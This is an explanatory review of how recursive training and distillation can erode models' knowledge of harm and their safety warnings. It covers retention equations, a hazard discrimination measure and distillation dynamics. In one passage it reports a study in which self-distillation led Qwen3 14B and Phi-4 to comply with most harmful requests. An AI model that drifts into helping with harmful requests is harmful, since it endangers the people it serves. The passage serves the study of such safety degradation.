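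A lineage of models could avoid every kind of collapse defined above and still lose important knowledge of harm. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) give an example from pictures of clothing and bags in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They trained an image model over six rounds on a mix of real and generated pictures, with noise added to some of the generated ones. At the end, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the model's output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, the number of safety warnings could stay level across generations while the warning about idling a car in a garage disappeared.

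### One equation for a lineage

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, describes what a lineage keeps with a single equation:

q(t+1) = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q(t)

Here q(t) is the share of items, such as rare words or facts, that generation t holds. Fresh human text supplies an item with probability φ, copying preserves it with probability σ, and the world changes and makes it false with probability u. The next generation holds an item if fresh text supplies it, or if the previous generation held it, copying preserved it, and it is still true.

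If each generation keeps 95% of the items it inherits (σ = 0.95), with no fresh text and no change in the facts, 60% of the items are left after ten generations, and eventually none are. If fresh text supplies 10% of the items in each generation, the share retained settles at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 69%. If 5% of the facts also change in every generation, the models eventually have 53% of the items correct and another 16% out of date.

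Most physical dangers hardly change, so u should be close to zero for tacit harm knowledge. Carbon monoxide will be as poisonous in twenty years as it is now, so an old warning about it is as useful for training as a new one. Developers who keep their old human text are fairly well protected. The exceptions are new products, whose dangers are missing from the training text until somebody writes about them.

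φ can differ from the share of fresh text in the training data. In one of Le's experiments, a training set with 10% fresh text got about 15% of its rare words from that text, and one with 50% got about 60%. For tacit harm knowledge, φ could be much lower than the share of fresh text, because people seldom write this knowledge down.

### What Le's lineages lost

Le's simplest model predicts each word from the two before it. Le trained it on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, had it write a text of the same length, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for twelve generations. Le also used OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, with Wikipedia text for ten generations. The table shows how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) remained in the training text, compared with the start.

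| Fresh human text in each generation | Darwin, after 12 generations | OPT-125m, after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | – |

Even a little fresh text stopped the decline, though the level stayed below the original. Le could predict these results for the Darwin lineages almost exactly from the random loss of words alone. The same calculation predicted that OPT-125m would keep only 33% of its rare words without fresh text, but the model kept 59%. This is probably because every generation restarted from OPT's original weights, and OPT had already learned many rare words from human writing.

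Copying couldn't degrade those original weights, so they acted as a reserve. Makers of distilled models often start from a pretrained base model too, so their students would have a similar reserve. This may not prevent every loss, because *SIGMA* (2026) also restarted from the same base model each time, and the variety of the models' output still shrank slightly but steadily over 50 generations.

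Counting words in a training text doesn't show what a model knows, so Le also invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and asked OPT-125m where they lived. Some lineages restarted from the original weights in each generation, while others inherited the weights of the generation before. These are the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10:

| Lineage | Correct if facts never change | Correct if 40% change each generation | Outdated answers at 40% change |
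|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted each time | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Inherited weights | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| Only fresh text | 55% | 53% | At most 3% |

The restarted models did badly because the original weights contained nothing about invented people. By the same logic, the original weights would protect a warning that the base model had already learned, but not one that only later generations had learned.

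Inheriting weights helped a great deal in tests with invented facts when those facts stayed the same. Le got the opposite result with real research abstracts: models that inherited weights became worse at predicting rare words than models that restarted, and they were still getting worse at the end. The abstracts are probably closer to how warnings about harm appear in text, because the invented facts were all of one simple kind and came up repeatedly.

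### Filters that remove the unusual

Developers usually filter generated text before training on it, and Le found that a poorly chosen filter can be worse than not filtering. When OPT-125m trained on the half of its output to which it assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when it trained on a random half. If a model mentions carbon monoxide in only one of ten replies about a cold car, a filter that keeps the most typical replies will tend to discard that one.

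Filters that test whether a text is useful seem safer. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), two 7-billion-parameter models trained on their own output for ten generations. One filter kept the 70% of passages that scored best on tasks such as answering questions from the passage. Only this filter preserved a systematic link between sentences' form and meaning, which was lost when a random 70% was kept. Guo and colleagues measured language structure rather than knowledge, but the same approach could also help preserve knowledge. A filter for household advice could check whether a reply deals with the hazard instead of how normal it sounds.

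### Who writes the fresh text?

New models need fresh text to train on, but people who can ask a model may stop finding things out for themselves. Le represents this by assuming that a correct answer is worth 1 and that finding it independently takes effort c, measured on the same scale. People switch to the model whenever it serves them better, and the next model trains on what they write. The model's accuracy then settles at 1 − c. With c = 0.3, the model is right 70% of the time, and people are no better off than they were without it. They do better if checking an answer takes little effort. When that effort is 0.05, the average benefit rises from 0.70 to 0.93.

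Le tested this part only in simulations. It also depends on people writing down what they find out, and they don't do that with tacit knowledge of harm. Nearly every driver could know not to idle a car in a garage, and the next model's training data might still contain few examples of that warning.

### Hazard discrimination capacity

Du and colleagues approach the problem from physics. Instead of counting facts, they ask how well a model separates ordinary inputs from hazardous ones. R is the chance that it answers an ordinary input normally, and S is the chance that it refuses or responds cautiously to a hazardous one. The model's hazard discrimination capacity is

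K = logit(R) + logit(S)

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A model that guesses has a K of 0, and one that gets 98% of both kinds right has a K of about 7.8.

Du and colleagues mostly have refusals in mind, but the definition also works for warnings. These are the K values for the three invented models in the household test proposed earlier, which asked each model about 100 hazards and their harmless twins:

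| Model | Warned about the hazard (S) | No false alarm about the twin (R) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Compressed version A | 60% | 92% | 2.8 |
| Compressed version B | 90% | 40% | 1.8 |

Version B warns most often but has the lowest K, because it is poor at distinguishing dangerous situations from safe ones. Making a model more cautious without improving its judgment leaves K unchanged. If the original's makers raised its warning rate to 95% this way, the share of safe twins without a false alarm would fall from 90% to about 65%.

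Du and colleagues checked this trade-off against an earlier experiment in which researchers varied how readily a version of Llama 3 8B refused. K, which should be constant under the theory, stayed between 3.2 and 3.8 as S fell from 98% to 71% and R rose from 37% to 92%. The fit was looser for a version also trained on harmless requests resembling the ones it should refuse, with K ranging from 3.3 to 4.9.

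Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar fit in a second refusal experiment. They also proved an upper limit on K that doesn't depend on the physics. Suppose that no internal state of a model is more than 10 times likelier with ordinary inputs than with hazardous ones, or more than 20 times likelier the other way round. The model's reply depends only on its internal state, so it can be at most 10 times likelier to answer ordinary inputs than hazardous ones, and at most 20 times likelier to refuse hazardous inputs than ordinary ones:

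R ≤ 10 × (1 − S) and S ≤ 20 × (1 − R)

If we divide each inequality by its bracket, multiply the results and take the logarithm, we get K ≤ ln(10 × 20) ≈ 5.3. For a model that is equally good at both tasks, the first inequality is stricter and limits accuracy to about 91% on each.

If compression makes a model's internal states for dangerous and safe situations more alike, this limit falls, and adjusting how readily the model warns can't make up for it. The limit is hard to use in practice, though, because some internal states of a real network probably occur with only one kind of input. The ratio is then infinite, and the theorem rules nothing out.

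### What happens to K when students become teachers

Du and colleagues then let each student teach the next. For models that are equally good at both tasks (R = S), K changes from one generation to the next according to

dK/dl = −aK + 4γ tanh(K/4)

where l counts the generations. The number a is the share of its teacher's K that a student lacks before distillation, because it is smaller. The other number, γ, measures how strongly distillation pulls the student's choices toward the teacher's. The first term is therefore the loss from shrinking the model, and the second is what the teacher restores. When K is small, the second term is about γK, so K can recover only if γ is larger than a.

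The equation and a version of it for models that lean toward answering or refusing together give three possible outcomes. All the examples in the table have γ = 0.1.

| Outcome | Example | What happens to K |
|---|---|---|
| Stable transmission | a = 0.05, R = S | Settles near 7.7, with R and S at about 98% |
| Complete loss | a = 0.15, R = S | Falls to 0, with R and S at 50% |
| Depends on the first teacher | a = 0.03, students lean strongly toward refusing | Falls to 0 from a K of 4, but rises to about 13 from a K of 7 |

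A complete loss can take many generations. With a = 0.15, a lineage that starts with R and S at 98% would still have both at about 83% after ten generations. In the last example, the students lean so strongly toward refusal that they would refuse 95% of inputs if they couldn't tell one input from another.

Yi and colleagues solved the equations exactly for two other kinds of lineage, and the predictions depended on where each student was assumed to start. If every student starts from the same model, the first teacher's influence soon fades. For example, if the students would get 88% of ordinary inputs right on their own and γ is 1, that influence halves with each generation, and the lineage's score settles at about 97% whatever the first teacher scored.

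If each student instead starts with most of its own teacher's tendencies, later students exaggerate whatever the first teacher usually did. If the first teacher handles more than half of each kind of input correctly, later students keep its judgment, provided that they don't lose too much by being smaller. For γ = 0.1, the limit on that loss is about 9%.

This would make unprompted warnings rarer, and even large models often omit them. Gemini 2.5 Flash replied safely to only 45% of the risky requests in *GrandGuard*. If the first teacher had that score, then with γ = 0.1 and a 5% loss per generation, its descendants would eventually handle only about 2% of such requests safely.

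No one has compared these predictions about generations with real models. The published checks cover only the trade-off between R and S within a single model, and they use refusals. One prediction also looks doubtful. In Yi and colleagues' equations, a model becomes perfectly reliable and safe if it gets more than half of both kinds right and repeatedly teaches an identical copy of itself.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the reverse in a similar experiment. The teacher and the student were the same model, except that the teacher was also given a short remark such as "Excellent". The student learned to reply without the remark as the teacher did with it, then became the next teacher. The researchers trained the models on 20 harmful requests that the models had at first refused or answered safely,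 and the remark did not make the original models more likely to help. Yet on a separate test, Qwen3 14B went from complying with 31% of harmful requests to 97%, and Phi-4 went from 26% to 94%.

The experiment is limited evidence about lineages, because each round made a tiny update to one model rather than producing a new model, and training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect. Scores on math and on following instructions held up, so the models had probably changed their conduct rather than lost their knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that errors can build up when a model keeps learning from itself, even if every early example looks safe.

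### Do real models form long chains?

A long chain of distillation forms only when distilled models are used as teachers for other models. Du and colleagues write that some AI systems rely extensively on distillation, but there seems to be no survey of how many do, or of how often a distilled model becomes a teacher.

In the best-documented family of distilled models, DeepSeek's six R1 students all learned from the same 800,000 examples rather than from one another, so each was one step from its source. If each step preserves 95% of the warnings, every student keeps 95%, however many students there are.

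A single round of distillation can still make a model less safe, as it did for the students that Zhang, Liu and colleagues distilled from o1-mini. In languages with little training text, Qwen3 8B's rate of unsafe replies rose by 6.1 percentage points, more than twice its overall increase. Students of the same teacher are also likely to share its gaps. If the teacher never warns about sodium bromide, a user who switches from one student to another probably won't get the warning either.

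Some models have been compressed more than once. For example, Llama 3.2 3B is a pruned and distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, and many people run 4-bit copies of the 3B model. In Lin and colleagues' tests of moral judgment, those copies scored no lower than the 8B model, so the two rounds of compression caused no measured loss, though Meta's retraining may have hidden some damage from the pruning.

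New large models are even less like Le's lineages, because they train on enormous amounts of human text. Suppose people state a particular danger once in every ten billion words. A trillion words, about as much as Gordon and Van Durme searched, would contain around 100 such statements, so φ would be practically 1. A student trained only on a teacher's answers to math problems would probably see none, and its φ would be practically 0. The risk of accumulating losses is therefore much greater in repeated distillation than in training from scratch. (Even a hundred statements may be too few to learn from, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest.)

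Human text will probably make up a smaller share of future training data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates this by adding human and generated text in every generation while reducing the human share. It counts how many generations it takes for a model's scores to drop below a set level. According to Le's equation, the falling share matters less than whether a given warning still appears often enough in the remaining human text.

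Traits can sometimes pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated data, but Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, consider it an open question whether these traits survive repeated distillation.

### One to three rounds with mixed data

The most realistic test of a short lineage is *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Pythia models on mixtures of human examples and the models' own output. The main model had 6.9 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a test of everyday commonsense fell as the synthetic share grew:

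| Synthetic share | Commonsense | School math |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3% | 24.1% |
| 20% | 57.1% | 22.8% |
| 30% | 54.2% | 19.3% |
| 50% | 49.1% | 14.2% |

These figures are for a single round. Commonsense scores fell less than math scores, and up to 20% synthetic data did little harm to either. The team didn't filter the synthetic examples, though most developers would. The mixtures also contained fewer human examples as the synthetic share rose, so part of the decline may come from having less human data rather than copying. Larger models lost a smaller share of their math score, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that larger models generally degrade more when synthetic data differ significantly from real data.

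The study's results over several rounds are the most direct evidence on whether losses add up, but they are unreliable because the study gives two different figures for the first round. For math with 30% synthetic data, the team reports accuracies of 23.8%, 21.3% and 18.9% after one, two and three rounds, which suggest a gradual loss. The table of single-round results, however, gives 19.3% for the same model, test and mixture. If 19.3% is right, nearly all of the loss came in the first round.
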